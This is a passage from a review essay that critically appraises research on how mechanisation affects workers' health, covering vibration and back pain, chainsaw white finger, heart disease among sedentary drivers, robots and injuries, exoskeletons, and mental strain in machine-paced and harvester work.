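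Bovenzi and Schust also used a computer model of the spine to estimate the forces inside it. These estimates predicted pain better than the vibration at the seat did. That makes biological sense, but the model also takes in the driver's posture and body weight, so some of the improvement may come from those rather than from vibration.

For *Whole-body vibration exposure and chronic low back pain among heavy machine operators*, Nyarubeli, Sakwari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 632 people in Tanzania. Three-quarters were long-haul truck drivers, and the rest were operators in two large mines. The researchers took 141 vibration measurements and assigned each person the average for their type of vehicle. Low back pain in the previous 12 months, which the study counts as chronic, was reported by 42.5%. People whose daily vibration exposure, or A(8), was at least 0.5 m/s² were 22% more likely to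 report it than those with lower exposure (ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01–1.47).

This is weak evidence for an effect of vibration. Before adjustment, the difference was 15% and not statistically significant. The team adjusted for leg pain, which may have distorted the comparison because leg pain is often a symptom of the same back problem. Even after adjustment for vibration, mine workers were 36% more likely than truck drivers to report back pain, so something else about the mines or the miners mattered. The team also excluded anyone with a diagnosed chronic muscle or joint disorder, who may have been the people vibration had hurt most.

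The exposure figures are also doubtful. Nyarubeli and colleagues used the vector sum, so more vehicles exceed 0.5 m/s² than would under the EU's method. The figures for the mines don't fit the A(8) formula either. The machines there averaged 0.35 m/s², which gives an A(8) of at most 0.43 over a 12-hour shift, but the reported average A(8) is 0.63. The truck figures, 0.50 and 0.51, do fit.

### Necks

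*Prevention of musculoskeletal pain among professional drivers* (Lu, 2020) cites a review of 56 studies from 23 countries in which 53% of drivers had low back pain within a year and 42% had neck pain. These averages have no comparison group, so they don't show whether driving causes the pain.

Flodin, Rolander and colleagues (2018), in *Risk factors for neck pain among forklift truck operators*, studied a warehouse in southern Sweden where operators look up at shelves up to 12 levels above them and turn their heads at least 45 degrees to reverse. Of 150 operators, 49% had experienced neck pain, compared with 30% of 44 office workers. The main odds ratio is 5.19, but its confidence interval is wide, from 1.48 to 18.2.

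The ratio is far larger than one would expect from the gap between 49% and 30% because it counts anyone who had ever operated a forklift as an operator. That included 18 of the office workers and left at most 26 people who had never operated one. The researchers also dropped 16 people whose pain began before they took the job. Only 45% of the staff returned the questionnaire, and operators with sore necks may have been more willing to fill it in.

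The study tested head posture rather than vibration. People who worked with their heads tilted back, turned or bent to the side had three to four times the odds of neck pain. The risk was highest in the first few years. After three to four years of tilting the head back, the rate of neck pain was 5.3 times that of unexposed workers, but after ten years or more there was no clear difference. Flodin and colleagues attributed this to the healthy worker effect, since operators with neck pain had probably left the job.

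Evidence that vibration itself harms the neck is mixed. Tarabini and colleagues describe a survey of forest machine drivers, 34% of whom had neck pain. Those with pain more often found jolts uncomfortable, but calculated vibration exposure didn't explain who had pain. In a three-year study of professional drivers, however, neck and shoulder pain was associated with cumulative vibration, as well as with lifting, driving with a twisted trunk, poor psychosocial conditions and psychological distress.

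### Is vibration the cause?

The forest drivers show why self-reports are a problem. If a sore neck makes every jolt feel worse, a study that asks people about both their pain and their machine's vibration will find a link even if vibration doesn't cause the pain. The Swedish cohort avoids this problem because its researchers took exposure from job titles and diagnoses from hospital records. The hospital register also continued to cover men who had left the industry, whom a workplace survey would miss.

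Posture and sitting are harder to rule out as causes. People who spend the day on a vibrating seat also sit for hours, often twisted to see behind them, and many of them lift things when they get out. Evidence from helicopter pilots suggests that vibration isn't the only cause of back pain. In one set of flights that Tarabini and colleagues describe, daily vibration exposure, A(8), was only 0.32 to 0.51 m/s², yet many of the pilots reported back pain. The researchers suspected that the pilots' posture contributed to it.

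A study of port workers offers better evidence that vibration contributes to back symptoms. Forklift drivers, whose machines' vibration averaged 0.9 m/s², had back symptoms more often than maintenance workers at the same company, who did manual work without whole-body vibration. Forklift drivers also had more frequent symptoms than crane drivers, whose machines averaged 0.22 or 0.53 m/s², depending on crane type. Crane drivers sit too, so sitting alone is unlikely to explain the forklift drivers' symptoms, but forklift drivers may also twist more.

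Scans have not settled whether vibration damages spinal discs. Wahlström and colleagues cite a study that used magnetic resonance imaging to compare professional rally drivers, who endure very strong vibration, with a control group. It found no difference in disc height, bulges or herniations. Other imaging studies have also found no link. These findings count against the idea that vibration steadily wears discs out.

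This evidence counts less against the idea that vibration causes pain, because disc damage on scans corresponds poorly to pain. Up to 70% of people without symptoms have a herniated or bulging disc on a scan. Laboratory work also suggests how vibration could plausibly do harm. The spine resonates at about 5 vibrations per second and again at around 9 to 13, so it moves most at those frequencies. Vibration tires the back muscles and raises the pressure inside discs, and researchers have produced herniations by vibrating sections of spine from dead bodies.

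Strong vibration over many years probably contributes to low back pain and sciatica. How much it contributes is much less certain, but the better-controlled comparisons put the increase in risk well below a doubling.

Shorter driving hours reduce sitting, twisting and vibration all at once, so for prevention it may not matter much which of them does the damage. Lu describes a study that followed transit drivers for seven and a half years and counted severe back injuries from compensation records. Injuries rose with weekly driving hours, and the results suggested that cutting driving to 20–30 hours a week would eliminate about 60% of them. That figure is an estimate, because nobody assigned the drivers to shorter hours.

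### Is there a safe level?

A graph in ISO 2631-1 plots vibration against hours of exposure and marks a "health guidance caution zone". Researchers have not clearly documented harm below the zone, but the standard describes health risks as likely above it. For an eight-hour day, the zone runs from about 0.43 to 0.87 m/s² on the measure that A(8) uses.

Tarabini and colleagues conclude that the committee behind the standard agreed on these numbers as a practical compromise rather than deriving them from data on how risk rises with dose. The standard doesn't list the studies on which the boundaries are based. They find the zone reasonable for low back pain in seated drivers, but find no support for using it to predict neck or shoulder pain. Their paper is a narrative review, so they chose which studies to discuss, and one of them, Massimo Bovenzi, conducted several of those studies.

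Some operators have back trouble at vibration levels below the zone. Urban bus drivers in one study reported symptoms at around 0.4 m/s², so a low reading doesn't guarantee a healthy back. Bus drivers also sit all day, though, so the study doesn't prove that 0.4 m/s² is harmful. The Swedish cohort can't be used to test the EU's values either, because its exposure estimates are too rough.

Tarabini and colleagues would like to replace fixed boundaries with estimates of how likely a given exposure is to cause a given complaint. To illustrate the method, they fitted an equation to 1,391 observations of 598 drivers:

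Pain = 3.508 + 0.000014T − 0.083V + 0.00000228TV

Pain is a score from 0 to 10, T is lifetime hours of exposure and V is the daily vibration dose value. The last term adds more to the predicted pain from vibration the longer someone has been exposed. But the term before it is negative, so the equation predicts less pain with stronger vibration until a driver has driven for about 36,000 hours. Each group of drivers averaged between 11,000 and 21,400 hours.

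Vibration is very unlikely to protect anyone's back. It is more likely that drivers in pain move to smoother vehicles, or that drivers of smooth vehicles have other problems. Bus drivers in the data had an average pain score of 3.38, and operators of earth-moving machines averaged 3.37 despite a vibration dose over 70% higher. The researchers warn against relying heavily on the individual coefficients. Until data can separate the effects of vibration from those of posture and of who stays in the job, an employer can sensibly use 0.5 m/s² as a reason to buy better seats, but a reading of 0.4 doesn't prove that a cab is safe.

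## What happened to bodies when machines replaced or changed hand work

When researchers compare operators with other workers, any difference in health could partly reflect who took each job rather than the work itself. Examining people in the same job before and after a tool changes reduces this problem. Chainsaws are the best-documented case, because doctors in Finland and Japan examined forestry workers over several years as saws came to vibrate far less.

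### White finger

Vibration white finger affects the small arteries in the fingers, which normally narrow in the cold to save heat. After years of hand-arm vibration, these arteries can close almost completely, and one or more fingers turn white and numb until the blood returns. Vibration can also damage the nerves in the hand, which causes numbness and tingling between attacks.

A doctor who examines a forester on a warm day may find no sign of white finger. Researchers therefore ask about past attacks, or cool the fingers and measure how far the blood pressure in them drops. *Vibration-induced white finger and cold response of digital arterial vessels* (1998) reports results from this cooling test for 822 workers who used vibrating tools and 455 healthy people for comparison.

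Vibration damage from chainsaws takes years to show. *A decrease in the prevalence and severity of vibration-induced white fingers* (Pyykkö, Sairanen and colleagues, 1978) found that Finnish lumberjacks had used a chainsaw for about 5,500 hours, or five years, before attacks began. *A follow-up study of vibration-induced white finger due to chain-saw operation* (1986) found that the delay among Japanese state forestry workers averaged 6.4 years, or 6,000 to 7,000 hours, with a standard deviation of 3.7 years. Because the delays were this long, a study lasting one or two years would have missed most of the harm.

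White finger was most common among the Japanese workers who started using chainsaws in 1958–59, 62.6% of whom had it. New cases peaked in 1966, at 5% to 6% of workers a year. A smaller share of those who started in 1968–69 had the condition, but it still reached about 40% after 12 years. Giving up the saw helped only partly, as 50.2% of a group that researchers observed for more than 12 years still had white finger after their exposure ended.

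In Finland, saw vibration fell from about 14 m/s² in 1972 to 2 m/s² in 1990. Over the same years the prevalence of white finger among professional forest workers fell from 40% to 5%. The saws also got lighter, and complaints of weak hand muscles fell from 19% in 1975 to 9% in 1990.

Five hours of sawing at the old saw's 14 m/s² gives an A(8) of about 11 m/s², while five hours at the new saw's 2 m/s² gives about 1.6 m/s². The EU's daily action value for hand-arm vibration is 2.5 m/s². A forester would have passed it in about 15 minutes with the old saw but would need more than 12 hours with the new one.

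### Better saws, shorter hours or different workers?

Foresters may also have spent less time sawing, but shorter hours alone could hardly have cut A(8) to a seventh. A(8) grows with the square root of time, so with the same saw, they would have had to work a forty-ninth of the hours, or about six minutes a day instead of five hours.

Turnover is a more serious possibility. *Vibration syndrome among Finnish forest workers, a follow-up from 1972 to 1983* (1986) covers 118 workers at the start and 206 at the end, when the prevalence of white finger was down to 5%. If all 118 had stayed, nobody had recovered and every newcomer had been healthy, about 47 of the 206 (23%) would have had white finger. The real number was about 10, so most of the affected men must have recovered or left.

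Many workers with white finger recovered. Among 187 lumberjacks in eastern Finland, Pyykkö and colleagues found that its prevalence fell from 40% in 1972 to 25% in 1975, and the men who still had attacks had milder ones. In the Finnish municipality of Suomussalmi, 52 forest workers attended all 11 health surveys between 1976 and 1995. The share with white finger fell from 17% to 8%, or from about nine men to four. The same men were surveyed each time, so turnover can't explain the fall, though men who stay in forestry for 19 years may be unusually hardy.

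The new saws also seem to have prevented cases. Pyykkö and colleagues found white finger in 16% of 81 lumberjacks who had used only antivibration saws, compared with 40% of 501 others. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the 81 men had only just reached the average delay before onset of 5,500 hours, and some of them would probably have developed white finger later. Three newcomers in the 1972–1983 follow-up got white finger although they had never used an old saw.

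The redesign therefore probably explains most of the fall, and departures some of the rest. None of these studies had a group that kept the old saws, so nobody can calculate how much each contributed.

### Numbness did not follow the same path

Among the 52 men in Suomussalmi, numbness rose from 23% to 40% while white finger fell. The numbness had no clear link with their lifetime dose of vibration, but it was associated with pain in the arms and neck. The men were also 19 years older by the end. In the larger Finnish group, whose membership changed, numbness or tingling fell from 78% in 1972 to 37% in 1976, rose to 51% in 1983 and fell to 28% by 1990. The researchers attributed the rise to ageing and to holding muscles tense for long periods. The foresters considered the strain on their muscles and joints, which a better handle could do little to reduce, more harmful than the effects of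 vibration.

Nerve damage may also last longer than damage to the arteries. *Neurosensory component of hand–arm vibration syndrome* (Aarhus, Veiersted and colleagues, 2019) examined 27 sheet metal workers with symptoms in 1994 and again in 2017. Their hand numbness had not changed significantly overall, even though the men had stopped working with vibration an average of 8.4 years earlier.

A more recent redesign had less visible results. *A follow-up study of vibration-induced injuries in workers* (Gerhardsson, 2024) followed assembly workers at a Swedish wheel-loader factory. Soon after tests in 2018, the factory put foam on the handles of impact wrenches and insulated the spanners used to hold the nuts. Four years later, 36% of the 24 workers still using vibrating tools had white finger, up from 29%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their hands had become less sensitive to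 vibration, temperature and pinpricks. Some had mostly kept using the old tools, which makes it hard to judge the new ones. Gerhardsson thinks the workers would have got worse without the redesign, but the study had no comparison group with unmodified tools to test this.

The factory also shows a weakness in A(8). Most of the workers had nerve symptoms, although they tightened nuts for only a few minutes per shift and their daily exposure at follow-up was about 0.5 to 0.6 m/s², far below the EU action value. The standard calculation gives little weight to high-frequency vibration, and impact wrenches produce a lot of it. The foam cut the wrench's high-frequency peaks from 2,000 to 400 m/s² without changing its standard vibration reading.

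### Losing the exercise

Machines also save effort that may have been good for the worker's heart. *Coronary heart-disease and physical activity of work* (Morris, Heady and colleagues, 1953) compared the drivers and conductors of London's buses, trams and trolleybuses. Drivers sat for over 90% of their shift, while conductors climbed 500 to 750 steps a day. *Exercise and the heart*, a history of this research, gives the yearly rate of coronary heart disease as 2.7 per 1,000 drivers and 1.9 per 1,000 conductors. Of those who fell ill, 50% of drivers died soon afterwards, compared with 30% of conductors.

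But the drivers and conductors may have differed before they started work. Heady, Morris and Raffle (1956), in *Physique of London busmen; epidemiology of uniforms*, looked up the jacket and trouser sizes of 1,276 drivers and 994 conductors. The drivers were bigger round the chest and waist for their height and weight, even in the youngest age group, which suggests that the men who became drivers were already heavier.

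Body size doesn't explain the whole difference. In later follow-up, drivers of any build were more than twice as likely as conductors to have sudden death as their first sign of heart disease. Morris's team also examined 667 drivers and conductors and followed them for five years. Heart disease developed in 8.5% of drivers and 4.7% of conductors, and drivers had a higher rate than conductors with the same blood pressure.

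Driving through London traffic is also a demanding job with little control over the pace, which by Karasek's theory could cause strain even if sitting did not. In *Mortality in a cohort of transport for London workers*, bus workers had higher death rates than office workers, who presumably sat a lot too. That comparison also has problems, because no new bus workers joined the cohort after privatisation in 1994 and those left in it were older.

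The San Francisco docks are a closer example of technological change, because the need for heavy labour declined as the industry modernised. Paffenbarger, Brand and colleagues (1978), in *Energy expenditure, cigarette smoking, and blood pressure level as related to death*, followed 3,686 longshoremen for up to 22 years and checked each man's job every year. Men whose work used less than 5.2 kilocalories a minute had about twice the risk of a fatal heart attack (relative risk 1.97) and 1.46 times the risk of dying from any cause. Both figures are adjusted for age, smoking and blood pressure.

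Men in the lighter jobs still did physical work, using an average of 1,066 kilocalories above their resting needs in a ten-hour day, compared with 1,976 in the heavy jobs. In a 1975 analysis of the same docks, coronary deaths per 10,000 man-years were 26.9 in heavy jobs, 46.3 in medium jobs and 49 in light jobs, so nearly all the difference was between the heavy jobs and the other two groups.

Men with bad hearts may have moved to lighter jobs, which would produce the same pattern even if lifting had no benefit. To limit this problem, Paffenbarger and colleagues classified each man by his job at the start of the year, and they report that job changes in the previous four years made a negligible difference. Lighter work also had no clear link with deaths from cancer or accidents. If men in poor general health had moved into lighter jobs, deaths from other diseases would probably have been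 higher in those jobs too. Men who had moved to lighter jobs many years earlier because of heart trouble could still have affected the result.

### When heavy work does not protect

Later research on a wider range of jobs casts doubt on the idea that heavy work is good for people. In 2018, Coenen and colleagues pooled 17 studies of 193,696 people. Men with high physical activity at work were 18% more likely to die during follow-up than men with low activity (confidence interval 5% to 34%). Women were 10% less likely to die, but the confidence interval included no difference. *The physical activity health paradox* (Quinn, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer analysis of 590,497 people with the same split between men and women. Leisure-time exercise, by contrast, was associated with a lower risk of death in both. Researchers call this a paradox because physical activity should presumably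 affect the body in the same way at work and at leisure.

The heart may respond to how exercise is spread over the day. Physical work often involves hours of low or moderate effort with too little rest, which raises heart rate and blood pressure without improving fitness much. People who run or play football exert themselves harder for a shorter time and then recover. This difference could partly explain the early results, since conductors climbed stairs in short spells and Paffenbarger thought that repeated bursts of hard work protected longshoremen.

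The other explanation is that men in heavy jobs differ from other men in income, smoking and much else, and statistical adjustment removes only part of the effect of these differences. Two large studies with thorough adjustment reached opposite results, according to *Occupational physical activity, all-cause mortality and incidence of cardiovascular diseases*. Norwegian men in heavy jobs lived longer, while heavy work in Denmark was associated with more heart disease and earlier death. A meta-analysis of 655,892 people, *Physical activity at work may not be health enhancing*, found no overall link between physical activity at work and deaths from cardiovascular disease.

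The results also depend on how activity is measured. Quinn and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 807 people in which those who reported high activity at work had a 65% higher risk of cardiovascular events, though the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a lower risk. When the researchers measured the same people with activity monitors, high activity at work was associated with a 57% lower risk.

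Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether operating an excavator is better or worse for a worker's heart than digging with a shovel. The effect probably depends on how exhausting the digging was and on what the operator does after work.

### Robots and injuries

Industrial robots automate work rather than augment it, since they take over tasks such as welding and lifting. They still affect the people who work near them and those they displace. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) examines the United States and Germany.

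For the United States, Gihleb and colleagues measured exposure to robots by commuting zone, an area where people live and work. Such measures usually combine the local mix of industries with the number of robots installed per worker in each industry, so a zone full of car factories has high exposure. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors less exposed to robots. This supports the idea that robots caused the fall, because a general improvement in safety would have reduced injuries in those sectors too. Luo and colleagues report on VoxDev, a development economics website, that industrial robots also improved workplace safety in Chinese cities.

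The American zones with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems. These figures cover whole communities, including people who had lost their jobs or feared losing them, so they don't show that working beside a robot harms mental health. In Germany, the researchers followed individual workers over time. A similar increase in exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of their jobs by 4% and disability by 5%, with no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life.

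Warehouse robots are closer to augmentation when they bring shelves to a worker who then picks out the goods. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injuries at more than 140 Amazon warehouses. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries. With these percentages, total injuries would fall only if severe injuries had been almost twice as common as minor ones before robots were introduced.

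The increase in minor injuries fits the theory of work intensification. The robots spare workers some dangerous tasks, but workers repeat the remaining movements faster, especially in peak periods. Automation can raise warehouse productivity two- to four-fold, according to George Mason University, and pickers may have to move their wrists and shoulders faster as a result.

OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's report that Amazon warehouses with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than those without. Other reports may define a serious injury differently. Warehouses with robots may also differ in size, products and pace, so the 54% difference is not an estimate of the effect of introducing robots at a given site.

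### Do exoskeletons weaken muscles?

An exoskeleton is a frame that a worker wears to support the arms or back, often with springs instead of motors. Researchers can use it for the most direct physical test of whether help makes people weaker, because the worker does the same job with less muscular effort. They could measure workers' shoulder strength, give half of them an exoskeleton for a year, and then measure everyone again without it.

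There seem to be no published trials of whether wearing an exoskeleton makes muscles shrink or weaken. Researchers have mostly measured the electrical activity of muscles while people wear the device. *Biomechanical Effects of Using a Passive Exoskeleton for the Upper Limb*, a small pilot study at a wool textile company, found that an arm exoskeleton reduced activity in the workers' shoulder muscles whatever the task. The paper also reports that in existing research, simulated tasks last from a few seconds to 45 minutes, and studies at real workplaces last one shift at most. These periods are far too short to detect muscle loss or weakening.

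Exoskeletons can reduce the work of some muscles while increasing that of others. *Using a Back Exoskeleton During Industrial and Functional Tasks* reports a laboratory trial in which muscles in the back of the thigh and along the spine worked less in most tasks, but a calf muscle worked harder. According to a systematic review, *Sensor-integrated industrial exoskeletons for ergonomic risk reduction*, supporting one part of the body can change the load on others. *Adverse Effects Due to the Use of Upper Limbs Exoskeletons* reports that some devices also affect balance and increase the risk of tripping.

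Muscles weaken when people stop using them, as a leg does in a plaster cast. But a worker in an exoskeleton still lifts both arms hundreds of times a day, and may have more energy left for exercise in the evening. It is an open question whether the exoskeleton reduces effort enough to weaken the worker.

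## Field studies of mental strain in machine work

Machines that reduce physical effort can still exhaust the people who operate them. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions criticised conditions in mechanised factories, and reformers wanted better evidence of how the work affected people. Swedish researchers looked for that evidence at a sawmill.

### The sawmill study

Johansson recalls in *Workplace stress* that she coordinated the study in 1974 at a mill just south of the Arctic Circle. She published results with Aronsson and Lindström in 1978. The team compared 14 workers who cut, edged and graded wood at the machines' pace with 10 who did repairs, maintenance and other work that left them more freedom.

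The researchers measured adrenaline and noradrenaline, two hormones the body releases under stress or effort. According to revision notes on GoConqr, a website for students, workers gave urine samples four times a day and rated their mood and alertness. They did the same on a day at home, staying up as if they were at work, so the researchers could compare each person's working and resting levels.

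*Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* (Hurrell and Colligan, 1987), a review of this research, reports that the machine-paced workers had higher levels of both hormones. The shorter a job's work cycle (the time before the same task starts again), the more adrenaline the workers excreted. In the paced group, adrenaline kept rising until the end of the shift, while in the comparison group it fell. The paced workers also felt more irritated, were absent more often, and had more psychosomatic, cardiovascular and nervous complaints.

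The study had only 24 people, so a few unusual workers could have changed the averages a lot. Besides working at a different pace, repairers walk around, talk to people and solve a different problem each time, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered. A high adrenaline level is also not an illness in itself.

Shift work and the type of pay are less likely explanations, because both groups worked shifts and earned a piece rate based on the group's output. But if everyone's pay depended on how fast the people at the saws worked, the piece rate may still have put more pressure on them.

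Hurrell and Colligan cite two publications on paced sawmill workers, from 1976 and 1978. Both appear to come from this one study, so their agreement isn't a replication.

### Pressure and boredom

A job overloads people when it requires more than they can comfortably do, and underloads them when it uses too little of their ability. Machine-paced work can do both at once. Someone who has to grade a board every few seconds is always rushed but uses few skills. In the sawmill and several other workplaces that Hurrell and Colligan review, workers complained most often of monotony. Paced workers also often felt that their abilities were wasted.

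Pressure and boredom seem to have different effects. Broadbent and Gath interviewed workers at a British car plant, where medical records had shown that anxiety was common on the assembly line. Workers in paced jobs were more anxious but not more dissatisfied, while the reverse was true of workers in repetitive jobs. This fits Karasek's theory that strain comes from heavy demands without control, since a repetitive job that people do at their own speed can be dull without being stressful.

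Larger studies also link pacing to strain. On a questionnaire, more than 2,000 operators of paced letter-sorting machines reported worse moods on all six scales than postal workers without machine pacing. Over two years, a group of 700 paced telegraphists was absent more than a group of 800 self-paced workers. But Hurrell and Colligan warn that field studies of pacing generally failed to account for differences in age, pay, shifts and length of employment. Absences that seem to result from pacing may therefore be due to night shifts, for example.

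Laboratory experiments can hold the task and its speed constant. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work from the International Labour Organization, blood pressure and heart rate rise more when people work at an externally set pace than when they choose to do the same tasks at the same rate. Lack of control over the pace therefore seems to add strain beyond that caused by speed. However, one experiment with a paced stapling task found no rise in either measure, and experiments are far too short to show whether pacing makes people ill.

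More automation doesn't always mean more stress. *The influence of production systems on physiological responses* reports a study of 16 women who sorted wooden slats on three production systems with different degrees of automation. The job is repetitive and demands intense concentration and quick decisions. The women's adrenaline and noradrenaline levels were 14% lower on the most automated system. Each woman worked on all three systems, so differences between people can't explain this result, though they could explain the sawmill result.

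In a year-long study of industrial workers, 45% preferred self-paced work, 45% preferred machine-paced work and 10% disliked any kind of work, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011). Excavator operators usually set their own digging pace, so the sawmill results apply mainly to sites where a queue of trucks or a tight schedule sets it.

### From chainsaw to harvester

A harvester is a forestry machine that fells a tree, strips its branches and cuts the trunk into logs. One operator in a cab controls it with small finger movements. Axelsson describes in *The Mechanization of Logging Operations in Sweden* how such machines replaced chainsaws in the country's large forestry companies. Between 1970 and 1990, the mechanised share of final felling rose from 25% to 85%.

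| | Professional chainsaw operators | Logging-machine operators |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million hours, 1970 | 122 | 58 |
| Accidents per million hours, 1990 | 63 | 17 |
| Noise after improvements | 95 dB(A) | Below 80–85 dB(A) |
| Frequent complaints | Lower back | Neck, shoulders and arms |

In 1990, machine operators had 73% fewer accidents per hour than chainsaw operators. Chainsaw crews may have worked on steeper or more awkward sites, which could explain part of the gap. But the machines also reduced the hours of work needed to harvest the same amount of timber. Accidents in Swedish forestry as a whole fell by 83% between 1970 and 1990, although the annual harvest stayed about the same.

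Accidents among machine operators also fell by 70% over the same period, so replacing the chainsaw accounted for only part of the improvement. Many early accidents happened when operators slipped while climbing onto a machine or repairing it, and manufacturers added steps, handles and automatic lubrication. Whole-body vibration also fell below the international exposure limits of the time.

However, the operators had new complaints. Axelsson and Pontén (1990) studied 1,174 logging-machine operators and found that between 27% and 60% had symptoms of repetitive strain in the neck, shoulders or arms, depending on their age and years in the job. In several studies, about half of operators overall had such symptoms.

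None of these percentages shows that harvesters cause more pain than chainsaws. They include mild symptoms, and chainsaw operators often had bad backs from lifting timber in awkward positions. The clearest change was in the type of strain, because the harvester replaced heavy whole-body work with hours of sitting and thousands of small movements by the same muscles.

The job also became more mentally demanding. For each tree, the operator decides which way it should fall, positions the cutting head without damaging nearby trees and chooses where to cut the trunk. A wrong cut can make valuable timber cheap. The operator does all this alone in the cab. Paced factory workers often complained that they couldn't talk to colleagues, so isolation may plausibly strain harvester operators too, but the accident and symptom figures can't show how much.

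### What eye movements show

In *Eye-Tracking in Assessment of the Mental Workload of Harvester Operators*, Naskrent, Grzywiński and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this workload in Polish forests. Twenty-four experienced operators wore glasses that recorded their eye movements during four half-hour periods in a shift of about eight hours. Six operators cleared storm-damaged forest, six thinned older forest, six felled whole stands by day, and six felled whole stands by night.

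The glasses recorded saccades, the quick jumps eyes make between resting points. Earlier research suggests that saccades become shorter and more frequent, and pupils widen, as mental workload increases. During felling, saccades lasted an average of 38.7 milliseconds in thinning and 33.1 in night-time clearfelling. Operators made more than ten saccades a second while processing trees at night. Naskrent and colleagues took this as a sign of greater strain, and suggested that the causes included poor visibility at night and large trunks that needed several cuts.

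The pupil measurements are harder to interpret because pupils widen in the dark as well as under strain. Average pupil diameter during saccades while felling was 5.57 mm at night and 2.91 mm in storm-damaged forest. Judged by pupil size alone, the storm-damaged sites would have been the easiest, even though operators had to work around uprooted trees there.

Different operators worked in each condition, so differences between the groups could partly reflect the operators themselves. The statistical tests used tens of thousands of eye measurements, which makes even small differences statistically significant, but each group had only six people. The results also conflict with older studies cited by Axelsson, which recorded particularly high mental workload in thinning. Operators may well find some kinds of felling harder than others, but eye-tracking hasn't yet established which. The study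 also didn't compare harvester operators with chainsaw operators, so it can't show whether mechanisation increased mental workload.

### Long weeks in the forest

Harvesters are expensive, so their owners want to run them for as many hours as possible. Independent contractors owned 32% of the logging machines in Swedish industrial forestry in 1985–86 and 70% by 1992–93. These contractors worked an average of 58.6 hours a week, yet health surveys found no clear differences between them and operators employed by forestry companies.

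Long hours may still be harmful. Contractors who became ill may have sold their machines and left. Those who stayed had more say over their work, which might have offset some of the strain. Many also faced uncertain finances, which gave them a reason to keep working with a sore neck.

In *The Relationship Between Psychophysiological and Psychological Parameters of Job Stress*, Korneeva and Simonova (2025) followed 47 loggers in Russia's Arkhangelsk region in July 2024. Most ran harvesters and other logging equipment or drove trucks. They worked 12 hours a day for 15 days without a day off, switching between day and night shifts halfway through, and then had 15 days at home. The researchers lived at the sites and tested the loggers every morning and evening.

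The beginning and end of the 15 days were more stressful than the middle. At first the loggers felt comfortable, but measurements of their hearts and circulation showed strain, so a questionnaire about comfort would have missed some of it. By the end they were very tired, although their bodies still coped with the work.

The loggers had the same jobs throughout, so the machines alone can't explain why some days were worse than others. Adjusting to camp life and accumulated fatigue are more likely reasons. But the study didn't include loggers who went home every night, so it can't show how much strain the fly-in schedule adds. The tests also varied in quality. One used people's rankings of eight colours to estimate stress, a method with little scientific support.

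Loggers in the team whose members got along better were in a better state throughout. But Korneeva and Simonova compared only two teams, which also differed in age and experience, so this is at most a hint that getting along with colleagues protects people from strain.

### Robots and mental health in China

Industrial automation could improve mental health by taking over unpleasant work, or worsen it by threatening people's jobs. In *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied 7,731 employed people in China. They estimated each city's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries, and compared this with how often people felt depressed, nervous, restless or hopeless, found everything difficult, or thought life was meaningless.

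People in cities with more robots had better mental health on all six questions, but the differences were small. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure went with an improvement of about 0.06 points on the five-point depression question, or 0.07 standard deviations, and the other differences were smaller. Workers in these cities also earned more and worked shorter hours, which Yang and colleagues think explains the result. They argue that China had a shortage of factory workers, so robots filled vacancies instead of displacing workers.

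Yang and colleagues used only the 2014 wave of a panel survey that returns to the same people, so they couldn't observe whether anyone's mental health improved after robots arrived. They adjusted for differences in local wealth, wages and unemployment, and used American robot data to reduce the risk that something else about the cities caused the result. But the sample included employed people in all kinds of work, many of whom may never have been near a robot, and left out anyone who had lost a job to one.

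Wei and Li (2022), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers*, analysed a 2018 survey of 550 manufacturing workers. Those whose employers used advanced automation, robots or AI had fewer symptoms of depression than the others, scoring 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 60, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

Workers at the automated firms were more likely to work overtime, so shorter hours can't explain this difference. These workers were also more satisfied with their working environment, which accounted for about 12% of the difference. Wei and Li suggest that machines had taken over some of the dull, dirty and dangerous tasks. The benefit was clear only among workers with no more than a middle-school education, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that better-educated workers benefited less. Automated firms may also be larger or better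 run, and the analysis didn't adjust for firm size.

The robot study described earlier found no such benefit in the United States or Germany. Automation may strain workers less where labor is scarce and pay is rising. If so, the same robot could reduce or increase strain, depending on whether workers expect to keep their jobs.

### Would changing tasks help?

If long spells at one task cause the strain, job rotation is an obvious remedy. Axelsson recommended it for logging-machine operators, along with a wider range of duties and different working hours, to limit their time in the cab. He doesn't report testing whether it worked. The ILO Encyclopaedia also recommends interrupting paced work with rest or a different kind of work before workers' alertness drops, and letting them set their own pace on mentally demanding tasks.

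The women who sorted slats rotated between production systems, but the study compared the systems with one another. To test the effect of rotation, researchers would need to compare workers who rotate with similar workers who stay at one task.

The benefit of job rotation probably depends on what operators rotate to. Moving from a harvester to a forwarder, the machine that carries logs to the road, changes the decisions operators make, but they still sit in a cab and use hand controls. Repair work gets them out of the seat, but field maintenance was especially dangerous in the early years of mechanised logging.

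## Studies of how machines and AI changed the skill that jobs require

The harvester left its operator several decisions to make about every tree, while the machines at the Swedish sawmill left board graders a narrow task at a fixed pace. Researchers, mostly in studies of job deskilling, have argued for decades about which of these is the usual result of mechanisation. Much of the argument concerns one trade, the machinists who cut metal parts.

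### Planning and execution

Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution. Workers who plan a job have a lot of control over how long it takes. If the planning moves to an office, managers can set the pace and hire lower-paid workers to do the rest.

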